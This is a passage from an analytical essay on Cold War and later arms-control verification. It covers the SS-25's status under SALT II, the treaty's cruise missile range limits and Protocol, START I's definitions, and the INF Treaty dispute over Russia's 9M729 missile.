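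Reagan cited the SS-25 as one of two SALT II violations when he gave up the treaty's limits in May 1986. Weinberger counted 72 deployed missiles that June.

### The arithmetic of the 5% test

On throw-weight, the SS-25 counted as the old type only if

0.95 ≤ (SS-25 throw-weight ÷ SS-13 throw-weight) ≤ 1.05.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said in 1986 that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, found the same figure in a secret report to Reagan from December 1985. The treaty allowed an increase of at most 5%.

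Eight months earlier, in June 1985, the same reporter had given a larger gap. *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will* (Gertz, 1985) said the administration believed the SS-13 carried "only half the throw weight" of the SS-25, which would mean the SS-25 carried twice as much. The most likely explanation is a mistake with percentages. If the SS-25 lifts 50% more than the SS-13, then the SS-13 lifts two-thirds as much as the SS-25, but it is easy to turn "50% more" into "half". The government may also have lowered its estimate between June and December as it watched more tests. The 50% figure has better support because it appears in two separate accounts of official statements.

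Either figure is far outside the margin, so the Soviet claim could be true only if the American estimates were badly wrong. How badly is easy to work out:

| Estimated ratio | If only the SS-13 estimate was wrong | If both estimates were equally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | The SS-13's real throw-weight was at least 43% above the estimate | The SS-25 estimate was about 18% too high and the SS-13 estimate 18% too low |
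| 2 | At least 90% above the estimate | About 31% too high and 31% too low |

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, said in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's.

### What counted as throw-weight

The SS-25 had a "bus", a small powered platform that aims the reentry vehicle after the main rocket stages have burned out. The SS-13 had none. Under SALT II's definition, a bus normally counts toward throw-weight but a rocket stage does not. If the SS-13's last stage did the aiming, the equipment for it did not count. Some of the increase in throw-weight could therefore have come from moving that equipment from a rocket stage to a bus.

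The Americans' own estimates support the same conclusion. US intelligence analysts reportedly put the SS-25's reentry vehicle at between 40% and 50% of its throw-weight. On the scale above, that is 60 to 75 units, while the SS-13's entire throw-weight was 100. If these estimates were right, the SS-25's warhead may have been lighter than the SS-13's, with the bus and other equipment making up the rest of the throw-weight, even though Gertz described the SS-25 as carrying 50% more "warhead weight".

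This weakens the idea that the SS-25 was a much more destructive missile, but it doesn't help the Soviets' legal case, because the definition they signed includes the bus.

### How well anyone knew the SS-13

The Soviets began testing the SS-13 in 1965, when American sensors were much poorer, and deployed only 60 after trouble with its guidance and motors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States never obtained complete data on the missile's launch-weight or throw-weight.

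The Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, objected mainly that American intelligence on the SS-13 was less solid than on newer and more important Soviet missiles, as it reported in 1984. Miller, who taught defence studies at MIT, passed on the association's doubts in *SALT Shakers* (1985) and added, "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." NZPA's *Arms experts fault report* says the association's head, Spurgeon Keeny, later called the December 1985 report as a whole an "unbalanced assessment" because it ignored how much of the time the Soviets complied.

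Even well-observed missiles were hard to measure to within 5%. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper in the CIA's released files, put the American uncertainty about the volumes of existing Soviet ICBMs at around 10%. The paper mistakenly compares this with a 5% limit on volume. SALT II limits length and diameter separately, and a missile that grows by 5% in both gains about 16% in volume (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.16). But the paper's general concern about measurement uncertainty was sound. Analysts also needed about two years, from early 1973 to early 1975, to become confident about the size and throw-weight of the SS-19, and about as long for the SS-25.

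The administration responded with data from more test flights. By the end of 1985 it had data from over 20, and the secret report concluded that the SS-25 was "a completely different missile" from the SS-13. More SS-25 flights improved the estimate for that missile but added nothing to what anyone knew about the SS-13, which dated from the 1960s. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said the SS-25 "doesn't look anything like the SS-13", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported. His remark did little to settle the question, because length and diameter were the only aspects of appearance that the test covered. A State Department paper from before the SS-25 entered service listed the SS-13 among earlier solid-fuel missiles "of similar size", and based the American objection on throw-weight alone.

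The size of the gap was a better reply to the association's doubts. If the SS-25 estimate was right, the Soviet claim could be true only if American analysts had underestimated what the SS-13 could lift by about 30%. An error that large is unlikely but possible, since the US Air Force overestimated the Backfire's range by almost half. In January 1984, when there had been few tests, "probable violation" was a fair description. The firmer verdict of 1985 was also reasonable, though it depended on an estimate of the SS-13 that the administration did not publish.

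The Soviets also benefited from being able to choose their baseline. The rule required a new missile to match only one of the ICBMs that had already flown, not necessarily the latest, and the Soviets chose one that the Americans could not measure well. The more recent SS-16 also had a single warhead and three solid-fuel stages, but SALT II banned it by name, so matching it closely would have been a different violation. In February 1985 the White House ordered a study of whether the SS-25 complied with that ban. The Federation of American Scientists argued that American negotiators should have listed which old missiles the Soviets could modernise.

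### What the encrypted telemetry hid

During a test flight, a missile radios data on its own performance to the ground. This is telemetry, and in the SALT years each side listened to the other's. It can help analysts to work out weight. By Newton's second law, a missile's mass at any moment is its thrust divided by the acceleration that the thrust produces:

mass = thrust ÷ acceleration.

Just before the last stage stops burning, the remaining mass is little more than the empty stage and the load. Radar can track acceleration, but analysts have to get the figure for thrust from the missile's own data or from an estimate of its engines.

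For several years American negotiators could not mention telemetry, for fear of revealing what their side could intercept. A Soviet negotiator finally brought it up. The treaty lets each side encrypt its telemetry except where this "impedes verification of compliance". The Washington Post reported that American officials, both then and under Reagan, conceded that applying this exception was a "judgment call".

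A Soviet test missile typically sent its data over 40 to 60 channels. The Soviets had encrypted some of them since the mid-1970s, and they reportedly encrypted far more from about 1981. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American SALT II delegation, thought they increased encryption because the United States had made clear it would not ratify the treaty. They encrypted more than 90% of the SS-25's test data, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*. Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, described Soviet encryption of missile telemetry in general as "almost total".

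The charge that this broke the treaty is strong. Throw-weight was one of the quantities the treaty limited, and telemetry was a main source of evidence about it. When the Americans complained, the Soviets asked for specifics. Miller explained that the United States had originally avoided specific limits because they would have revealed what it could intercept. The complaint was hard to pursue for the same reason, since naming the channels they needed would have shown which ones the Americans could use.

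Encryption on the SS-25 does not prove that the missile was too heavy. The Soviets also encrypted tests of other missiles, and they had military reasons to keep performance data secret. The encryption could not explain the gaps in the SS-13 data, which went back to the 1960s, so unencrypted telemetry would have narrowed the uncertainty only about the SS-25.

The United States faced obstacles besides encryption. Its surveillance ships near the impact area in the Bering Sea were reportedly out of action for at least one test. According to the secret report that Gertz saw, the Soviets kept the missile's canister and launcher under cover at the launch site.

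### The warhead and the bus

The Americans made a second charge that did not depend on the SS-13's weight. If a missile of an existing type carried one reentry vehicle and a bus, SALT II required the reentry vehicle to make up at least 50% of the throw-weight. The negotiators wanted to stop a country from testing a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity, then quickly adding more warheads.

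If the SS-25 was a new type, it was the Soviets' second. If it was an old type, as they insisted, the 50% rule applied, and the Americans estimated that its reentry vehicle fell short. In January 1984 the administration was more definite about the 50% charge than about the new-type charge, even though it had usable data from only one test.

The Soviets replied that the real reentry vehicle did weigh more than half the throw-weight, and implied that they had flown a lighter package of instruments in its place. The United States could not rule this out after four or five flights. But unless the Americans had already allowed for a heavier warhead, this explanation would mean that the SS-25's throw-weight was higher than they thought, and further from the SS-13's. If the test package was 45% of the load, the bus and other equipment were 55%. A real reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least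 as much as that equipment to make up half the load, which would raise the throw-weight by at least 10%. If the package was 40% of the load, the increase would be at least 20%.

The Soviets had another defence that they chose not to use. A more flexible rule applied to single-warhead missiles without a bus, and the SS-13 had no bus. Some American officials expected the Soviets to argue that this rule also covered the SS-13's successor, the SS-25. The rule's wording counts against that argument, because it describes the equipment on the missile being tested, and the SS-25 had a bus.

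The shortfall's military importance is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists thought that a missile in the 40–50% range could carry at most one more warhead, and probably not even that. It also pointed out that the Scowcroft Commission, Reagan's panel on nuclear forces, favoured single-warhead missiles as less threatening. The United States was developing one, the Midgetman, which would have been its second new type after the MX. But Reagan's 1987 directive predicted a new version of the SS-25 that might carry several warheads. Such a version would have required more tests and probably further changes to the missile.

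### What START I changed

The START I negotiators gave up the uniform 5% margin. Under their definition, a missile is a new type if it differs from every type already declared in at least one of these ways:

- the number of stages, or the type of propellant in any stage;
- launch-weight, by 10% or more;
- the length of the first stage, or of the whole missile without its front section, by 10% or more;
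- the diameter of the first stage, by 5% or more;
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21% or more, but only if the length of the first stage has also changed by 5% or more.

The condition on throw-weight is probably there because inspectors can measure a rocket stage directly. Each side also declared technical data for its existing missiles and displayed the missiles to the other side's inspectors. The two sides exchanged recordings of telemetry from test flights and, with a few exceptions, stopped encrypting it.

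In the START data, the Soviets gave throw-weights of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25. The ratio is 1.67, which falls between the two figures in the American press. SALT II's margin would have limited a modernised SS-13 to 630 kg. The two treaties may have measured throw-weight slightly differently, but only a very large difference in method could explain the excess, so the American charge was very probably correct.

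If the parties had exchanged these numbers in 1979, they would have had little left to argue about in 1983. Under START I's definition, however, the SS-25 might have had a better chance of passing as an old missile. A 67% increase in throw-weight does not make a missile new unless the length of its first stage also changes, so the Soviets could have kept the old length and used lighter materials and better fuel, provided they stayed within the other limits. The negotiators did not have to decide whether the SS-25 was new, because they listed it and the SS-13 as separate existing types. The Soviet designations in that list, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, still reflected the old claim that the SS-25 was an improved SS-13.

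## Which cruise missiles SALT II limited, and for how long

During the SALT II talks, the United States was developing a long-range cruise missile small enough to fit in a torpedo tube, which was even harder to classify than the SS-25. The SALT II Protocol, a short annex to the treaty, limited cruise missiles launched from ships, submarines and the ground to a range of 600 km until the end of 1981. This limit is often described as covering all cruise missiles, but the treaty itself dealt with air-launched ones, in clauses meant to last until the end of 1985. It allowed thousands of them, at any range, as long as each side counted the bombers that carried them.

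Neither set of limits became legally binding, because the United States never ratified the treaty. The Protocol was to take effect on the same day as the treaty, so it reached its expiry date without ever being in force.

### One missile in several versions

The Pentagon proposed its cruise missile in June 1972, within a month of the signing of SALT I. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, found that officials wanted it partly as a bargaining chip. The Soviets already had naval cruise missiles and little reason to negotiate about them while the United States had nothing similar. By 1979 there were air-launched, sea-launched and ground-launched American versions, with the same engine and guidance system. The sea-launched version, the Tomahawk, was 6.2 metres long and 53 cm wide. An air-launched Tomahawk was competing for the contract to arm the B-52.

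A missile's launcher therefore revealed little about the missile. The START I negotiators met the same problem a decade later. Under their definition, a cruise missile was air-launched if any missile of its type had flown from an aircraft in a test, or entered service on a bomber, since the start of 1987. According to a commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, American officials chose that date so that the sea-launched Tomahawk, which had flown from an aircraft earlier, would not count as an air-launched missile.

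The warhead was just as hard to identify. The US Navy wanted a conventional anti-ship missile on many of its ships and submarines, and the Pentagon also wanted a nuclear version for targets on land. Huisken thought that both versions might look identical from the outside, not only to each other but also to the missiles launched from the ground and from bombers.

Test flights didn't reveal a cruise missile's maximum range either. An observer can roughly calculate how far a ballistic missile will go from its speed when its engines stop, but a cruise missile is powered for its whole flight, and its owner can end a test with fuel still in the tank. Missiles with the same body can also have very different ranges, because a conventional warhead is heavier and larger than a nuclear one and leaves less room for fuel. Range also depends on the route. The American missile navigated by comparing the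 height of the ground below with stored maps, which let it fly around mountains and air defences, but each detour reduced the straight-line distance it could cover.

### The 600 km line

The Protocol and the treaty share most of their definitions, which appear in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* and its companion text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979). To classify a missile, a party would go through these steps:

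1. Decide whether it was a cruise missile, which by definition delivers a weapon. If one vehicle of a type had flown or entered service as a weapon carrier, all vehicles of that type counted as weapon carriers. An unarmed drone escaped only if it looked different from outside.
2. Find its range, defined as the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the Earth's surface beneath the flight path.
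3. Check the test record. One flight beyond 600 km proved that a missile was over the line, although a missile could also be over the line without such a flight.
4. Apply the type rule. If one missile of a type could fly more than 600 km, all of them counted as long-range. A shorter-range missile escaped only if its external design set it apart.

On the most natural reading of step 2, detours count toward range. A missile that can fly 700 km along a winding route exceeds the limit even if its target is only 500 km away. The Americans had wanted a more generous measure for air-launched missiles, which at one stage were to have a range ceiling of 2,500 km. They argued that this should mean the straight-line distance from launch to target. The Pentagon wanted to allow 3,750 km of total flight, 50% more than the ceiling, to leave room for detours. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought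 3,250 km, or 30% more, was enough. Gromyko reportedly ended the argument in September 1978 by dropping the ceiling, saying, "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like."

The definition does not specify the altitude or speed of the "standard design mode", a gap Kissinger would have recognised from his questions about the Backfire. This hardly mattered for a missile that could fly 2,000 km, but two honest analysts could have disagreed about one that could fly 550 km near the ground and 700 km higher up.

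The type rule greatly affected the American programme because the Tomahawk had already flown more than 3,200 km in tests. Any missile that resembled it therefore counted as exceeding the range limit. Even a conventional anti-ship Tomahawk would have been covered, whatever its own range, unless the Navy made it look different.

These definitions covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, but the United States was slow to accept that. In 1977 its negotiators proposed a definition that would eventually have let aircraft other than heavy bombers carry conventional cruise missiles without being counted. They dropped the proposal in December 1978, after American officials had learned that the Soviets were testing an air-launched cruise missile from a Backfire bomber, over distances of about 1,200 km. If conventional missiles were exempt, the Soviets could arm Backfires with nuclear missiles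 and call them conventional. The United States decided that keeping its own conventional option was not worth that risk.

### Counting bombers instead of missiles

The rule for air-launched missiles came from a dispute over the word "missile". At Vladivostok in 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each missile on a bomber with a range over 600 km would count toward the ceiling of 2,400. The Soviets took "missile" to include cruise missiles, while the Americans said it meant only ballistic ones.

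Huisken sided with the Soviets, with good reason. The two delegations had discussed cruise missiles at Vladivostok, and the United States was not considering a long-range ballistic missile for its bombers. In the Americans' favour, Kissinger had first offered to limit bomber-launched missiles in return for limits on heavy Soviet ICBMs, and he got no new limits on those. But this is weak evidence about what the two leaders meant, because it shows only that the Americans had made a poor trade.

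If every cruise missile had counted, 120 B-52s with 20 missiles each would have used up the whole ceiling of 2,400.

In the final treaty, a bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as one, however many it carried, toward both the ceiling of 2,400 and the ceiling of 1,320 for MIRVed missiles and cruise missile bombers. MIRVed missiles could make up at most 1,200 of the 1,320, so each side could have 120 such bombers without giving up any MIRVed missiles.

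The negotiators also limited the average load to 28 cruise missiles per aircraft. The Soviets had wanted one place to cover 20 missiles, and the Americans had wanted it to cover 35. Every bomber of a type counted toward the average as carrying the largest load any bomber of that type could take. Current heavy bombers could have no more than 20 missiles each. The Americans were also considering converted transport aircraft with perhaps 60 missiles, and the Soviets argued that such an aircraft should count three times. Under the averaging rule it would count once, but its owner would need at least four bombers with 20 missiles each to bring the average down to 28, since (60 + 4 × 20) ÷ 5 = 28.

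Counting by type also meant that a bomber without cruise missiles could count as if it had them. Its owner could prevent this with an observable difference. Suppose that a country has 200 B-52s and equips 100 of them with long-range cruise missiles, while another country does the same to 30 of its 100 medium bombers:

| Fleet | Places under the 2,400 ceiling | Places under the 1,320 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
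| 200 B-52s, 100 equipped, with a visible difference | 200 | 100 |
| 200 B-52s, 100 equipped, no visible difference | 200 | 200 |
| 100 medium bombers, 30 equipped, with a functionally related difference | 30 | 30 |
| 100 medium bombers, 30 equipped, without one | 100 | 100 |

All the B-52s count as heavy bombers either way, so the visible difference affects only the lower ceiling. If the first country already has 1,200 MIRVed missiles, its total counted toward that ceiling is 1,300 with the visible difference and 1,400 without it, in which case it must give up 80 missiles or bombers. On a B-52, the difference did not have to relate to function. The US Air Force later added rounded fairings to the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, which made them easy to recognise from above.

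The medium bombers start outside both ceilings. Once the second country equips some of them with the missiles, the whole type counts as heavy unless the other 70 aircraft have visible features showing that they cannot carry the missiles, such as a bomb bay that is too short. To stop either side from getting around the rule with other aircraft, the treaty banned testing these missiles from anything but bombers, except for 16 test aircraft on each side.

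Both governments could apply this rule with some precision. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that the United States went over the limit on November 28, 1986, when it put its 131st cruise missile B-52 into service. The limit was 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and cruise missile bombers combined, so the United States must have had 1,190 such launchers at the time. Time noted that Reagan, who had given up the treaty's limits in May, could have stayed within this one by scrapping a Poseidon missile submarine.

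### Why both sides accepted a temporary clause

For missiles at sea and on land, there was no large aircraft to count. A submarine can fire cruise missiles from its torpedo tubes, so the number of tubes does not usefully limit how many missiles it carries. In January 1976 the two sides tried and failed to trade limits on these missiles for limits on the Backfire. The Americans then suggested leaving both weapons to the next round of talks, SALT III, with no limits in the meantime. The Soviets rejected this in 1976 and angrily refused a similar offer from Carter in March 1977.

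Two months later the negotiators found a three-part plan that deferred the matter and that the Soviets could accept. It consisted of a treaty lasting until 1985, a protocol of about three years for the hardest questions, and a statement of principles for SALT III. The negotiators then spent so long arguing over other issues that the protocol had only two and a half years left when Carter and Brezhnev signed it.

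The Protocol banned the deployment of cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km on ships, submarines and land-based launchers. It also banned flight tests of such missiles with multiple warheads that could be aimed at separate targets. Each side could still develop, build and store single-warhead missiles and test them at any range. An American proposal in May 1977 would have applied the 600 km limit to tests too, but by September the two sides had confined the limit to deployment.

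The Protocol's limits had little effect on American plans. The United States had started work on the ground-launched missile only in 1977, and NATO did not plan to deploy it before 1983. American officials argued that they could not have broken the limits even if they had wanted to. A permanent ban would have mattered more, because several European allies wanted the missile as an answer to the Soviet SS-20.

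The Soviets had first insisted on putting these limits in the treaty itself. They openly expected the Protocol to be extended, which is probably why they settled for it. Kissinger suspected that they were also counting on uncertainty about the future to slow the American programme. Many Europeans similarly worried that political pressure would make a temporary ban permanent. The two governments could sign the same clause partly because they expected different things to happen in 1982.

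### Did deferral save the treaty?

The argument that it did rests mainly on the record of the talks. Disputes over cruise missiles had halted them several times since early 1975. After the 1977 compromise the delegations still argued about these missiles, including whether the United States could pass the technology to its allies, but they could work on the rest of the treaty at the same time. Neither side would accept the other's terms for a permanent arrangement, and the Soviets had twice refused to sign a treaty with no limits on cruise missiles, so an interim ban was probably the only option left.

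But the Protocol also gave the treaty's opponents in Washington something to attack. It restricted American medium-range missiles, while the Soviet SS-20 was not limited and the Backfire bomber was covered only by a Soviet promise. Deferring the issue helped get the treaty signed but may have made it harder to ratify.

The case against deferral is that the Protocol restricted the wrong stage of the weapon's development. It allowed flight tests, which satellites and radars have some chance of detecting, but banned deployment, which they have very little chance of detecting when the missile is inside a torpedo tube. By the time the ban expired, the missile would be ready and far harder to limit. Huisken concluded in 1980 that the cruise missile had "successfully outrun arms control" and would probably go on doing so.

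A 1979 test ban would have come too late to prevent this, since tests had already shown the Tomahawk's range. A ban might have worked in 1974 or 1975, when the American programme was young and the Pentagon had not decided what the missile was for. Leaving the question unsettled at Vladivostok therefore did more to let the weapon mature than the Protocol did.

### What happened after 1981

The Protocol's expiry date passed without an extension or a SALT III. The United States began stationing ground-launched cruise missiles in Britain and Italy in late 1983, and deployed nuclear Tomahawks at sea in 1984. The Soviets deployed new missiles too. They restarted production of the Tupolev-95 bomber to carry one of them, the air-launched AS-15. An American intelligence official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine said this let them field the missile at least four years sooner than if they had waited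 for their next bomber.

The ground-launched missiles did not stay uncontrolled for long. In December 1979 NATO approved 464 of them, along with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, and offered to negotiate about weapons of this class. Eight years later the INF Treaty banned them all. Its negotiators banned both nuclear and conventional versions, which looked alike, so nobody had to identify a warhead or count permitted missiles. Huisken's prediction was wrong for the ground-launched version, even though the weapon was fully mature.

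He was closer to the truth about sea-launched missiles. The US Navy wanted conventional Tomahawks on many ships and submarines, which ruled out a ban on every missile of that shape. Limiting only the nuclear ones required a way to distinguish them from conventional ones. Thomas (1989) explained in the journal *Science & Global Security* that there were many more possible launchers than nuclear missiles likely to be deployed, and that one side could convert conventional missiles or build others in secret.

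Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in principle at Reykjavik in 1986 that a separate agreement could limit sea-launched cruise missiles. Edward Lacey, writing soon afterwards in the Naval Submarine League's *Limiting SLCMs*, outlined an agreement allowing each side 600 nuclear missiles, half on submarines and half on surface ships. He saw "nothing sacred" about the 600 km range threshold, and pointed out that a 300 km threshold would cover a number of Soviet anti-ship missiles, including some with a range of 550 km. But he opposed any agreement without effective verification, and negotiators never found a method both sides would accept.

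When the two countries signed START I in July 1991, they dealt with these missiles in identical political declarations outside the treaty. Every year, each side would announce the largest number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. The figure could not exceed 880. According to the official American analysis, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, this was more than the United States had or planned to have. The ceiling applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so each side could own as many as it liked. Conventional missiles were exempt, and there were no inspections to check the announcements.

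The 600 km line also survived. The Americans wanted the declarations to include shorter-range nuclear missiles, which could threaten their coastal cities. The Soviets, who had many such missiles, cited the SALT II Protocol as a precedent for leaving them out. The two sides compromised by agreeing to exchange confidential figures for missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 km. Critics who had feared that a temporary clause would set a precedent were partly right, since the definition outlasted the ban.

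Within three months the numbers hardly mattered, because President George H. W. Bush announced on September 27 that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear Tomahawks, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev responded with a similar withdrawal on October 4. American officials expected both countries to declare zero.

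## How the INF Treaty measured a missile's range

The INF Treaty was a total ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union still needed a way to determine a missile's range. They wrote one rule for ballistic missiles and another for cruise missiles, and Russia later tested a missile of each kind that was hard to classify. The United States gave the cruise missile, the 9M729, as its main reason for leaving the treaty in 2019.

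### Two rules for range

The treaty classed a ground-launched missile as "shorter-range" if it could fly between 500 and 1,000 km, and as "intermediate-range" if it could fly farther than that, up to 5,500 km (Reagan Library, 1987). It banned both classes, and the distinction mainly affected how soon each side had to destroy its missiles.

The negotiators listed eight existing types by name, among them the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II. For every other missile they defined range as follows:

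- a ballistic missile's range was "the maximum range to which it has been tested";
- a cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could cover before running out of fuel, defined almost exactly as in the SALT II Protocol.

The cruise missile rule is a capability test, so a missile could fall under the ban without ever flying far. For ballistic missiles, only the test record mattered. Four invented missiles show the difference:

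| Ground-launched missile | Farthest test | Farthest it could fly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic | 450 km | 600 km | Outside the ban |
| Cruise | 450 km | 600 km | Banned |
| Ballistic | 2,000 km | 6,000 km | Banned |
| Ballistic | 5,800 km once, then 2,000 km | 5,800 km | Outside the ban, as an ICBM |

A cruise missile's test flights may not reveal its full range, so analysts also have to estimate its weight and fuel capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

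The Iskander-M, a Russian ballistic missile, may be an example of a weapon whose tests understated its range. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann argues that it can almost certainly fly more than 500 km, but that Russia stayed within the treaty by originally testing it over shorter distances. The United States did not accuse Russia over this missile in 2014, but under the ballistic missile rule, that suggests only that American officials had not seen it fly more than 500 km. It does not support the conclusion in Kristensen (2014), *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, that the missile's range must be below 500 km.

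### Testing naval missiles on land

The ban applied only to ground-launched missiles, so both countries could keep missiles with the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft. Developers sometimes test such missiles from land, where tests cost less and it is easier to collect data. The treaty let them do this without turning a naval missile into a ground-launched one, on four conditions:

- the missile was not one "to be used in a ground-based mode";
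- the launch took place at a test site;
- the launcher was fixed in place and served only for tests;
- the launcher was distinguishable from launchers for ground-launched missiles.

Satellites can help check the conditions on the site and the launcher. But the condition on the missile depends on what its owner plans to do with it, and a capability test is meant to avoid that question.

### Two kinds of test, one missile

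In July 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, saying only that Russia had a cruise missile with a banned range. Kristensen warned at the time that the lack of detail would let Russian officials dismiss the charge as unsubstantiated. The United States did not release the missile's Russian name until late 2017.

In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that the Russian design bureau Novator had begun developing the 9M729 in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. He said Russia first flew it "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. The longest flight from the fixed launcher reportedly covered 2,070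 km.

The American conclusion takes three steps:

1. The long flights proved that the missile could fly more than 500 km.
2. The flights from a mobile launcher proved that it was a ground-launched missile.
3. The type rule extended the finding to every missile of that type, including any that had flown only short distances.

An observer who saw only one set of tests would have had no evidence of a violation. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) pointed out that Russia had technically never flown a cruise missile from a mobile launcher to a banned range, and that it had probably relied on this for plausible deniability.

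But if Coats was right, both sets of tests broke the treaty. The exception for fixed launchers did not cover a missile that Russia meant to base on land, so the long flights were violations when they happened. The short flights were violations too, because a cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover, even if it flew less far in a test. The tests looked lawful only to someone who did not know that Russia planned to base the missile on land, or that both sets used the same missile.

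This also helps explain why the United States took so long to accuse Russia. It knew by 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the government learned only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Until then, the tests could have been for a new naval or air-launched weapon.

### The display of January 2019

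For years Russia denied that it had any such missile. After the Americans released the missile's name, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said it could not reach 500 km. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had tested the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown "less than 480 km".

At a meeting in Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and show that it could not reach a banned range. In return, they wanted the United States to show that its Mk-41 launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can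 travel".

Eight days later, Russia showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and the missile's canister, but not the missile. American and other NATO officials stayed away. General Mikhail Matveevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said that the 9M729 was a version of an older missile, the 9M728, with a heavier warhead and better guidance. The 9M729 was 53 cm longer, but according to The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty Busting Missile* (2019), Russia said its range was 10 km shorter.

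Thompson was right about the display, because a canister's dimensions limit the size of the missile inside but don't show how its designers divided the space between fuel and warhead. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts Of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* compared the canister, about 7.9 metres long, with the RK-55, a ground-launched cruise missile that the Soviet Union gave up because of the INF Treaty. The RK-55 was about as wide as the canister and only 15 cm longer. A long-range missile could therefore have fitted in the canister if it had a smaller warhead and more fuel.

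A demonstration flight wouldn't have settled the question either, since Russia could have filled the tank only partly. Inspectors might have learned more by choosing a missile from an operational unit and measuring its fuel tank. But the treaty's on-site inspections had ended in May 2001, several years before the missile's first test flight.

### Doubts about the American account

Some independent analysts thought the Americans might have mistaken long flights of the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile, for flights of the 9M729. Novator was developing both missiles, and Russia could lawfully test the Kalibr from a fixed launcher on land. If the analysts were right, the 9M729 might be what Russia said it was, a modified 9M728 that had never flown more than 500 km.

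Parts of the American account fitted this theory. Coats said that Russia had developed other, permitted cruise missiles at the same time and tested them from the same site. American officials also said that the 9M729's mobile launcher closely resembled the 9M728's. After the display, however, US intelligence sources reportedly said that the real missile was too large for the canister Russia had shown and used a separate launcher. A much larger launcher should have been easier to tell apart from the 9M728's.

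The Russian account also had a gap. Matveevsky said that every test of a ground-to-ground missile at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit, but the list of tests at the briefing did not include naval missiles. He may have been denying the long flights or treating them as naval tests. The doubters reasonably complained that American officials could have published the date and distance of one flight but did not. Even so, the theory holds only if American intelligence misidentified a missile over several years of tests, which even its proponents considered a lot to assume.

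Another theory was that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a technical violation. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, rejected this in Arms Control Wonk's *Russian Cruise Missiles Revisited* (2015). He noted that the prefix 9M is a Russian army designation, and suspected that the 9M729 and the naval Kalibr looked identical from outside. The treaty could ban a ground-launched missile even if it closely resembled a lawful naval one. The United States, for example, had destroyed its ground-launched version of the Tomahawk under the treaty while keeping the naval version.

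Hoffmann took a different approach and calculated the range from Russia's own dimensions, using published data on the Kalibr's engine:

1. A missile 6.73 metres long and 51.3 cm wide has room for about 433 litres of fuel.
2. At 0.94 kg per litre, the fuel weighs about 407 kg.
3. The engine burns about 314 kg an hour at full thrust. Cruising at 800 km/h takes about 60% of full thrust, or 188 kg an hour.
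4. The fuel therefore lasts about 2.16 hours, which gives a range of roughly 1,730 km.

The result depends little on the assumed thrust. Even if the engine ran at full thrust for the whole flight, the fuel would last about 1.3 hours, enough for more than 1,000 km at the same speed. For a range below 500 km, the missile would have to carry less than 30% of the fuel that Hoffmann estimated. Russia's diagrams showed a small tank, but he found no evidence to support them.

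The method's weak point is that it also gives a banned range for the 9M728, which the United States never called a violation. Even if the 9M729's extra 53 cm were all fuel tank, the shorter 9M728 would have room for about 335 litres, enough to fly more than 1,300 km. Hoffmann accepts that the 9M728 may have broken the treaty too, and thinks it escaped controversy because Russia never tested it beyond 500 km. That would explain why the United States didn't object, but testing a cruise missile only over short distances did not make it legal. Alternatively, he may have overestimated the size of the tank in both missiles.

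His calculation still answers the most important doubt, because it does not depend on who was right about the test flights. Under the cruise missile rule, the 9M729 was illegal if it could fly 500 km, even if all the long test flights were of Kalibr missiles.

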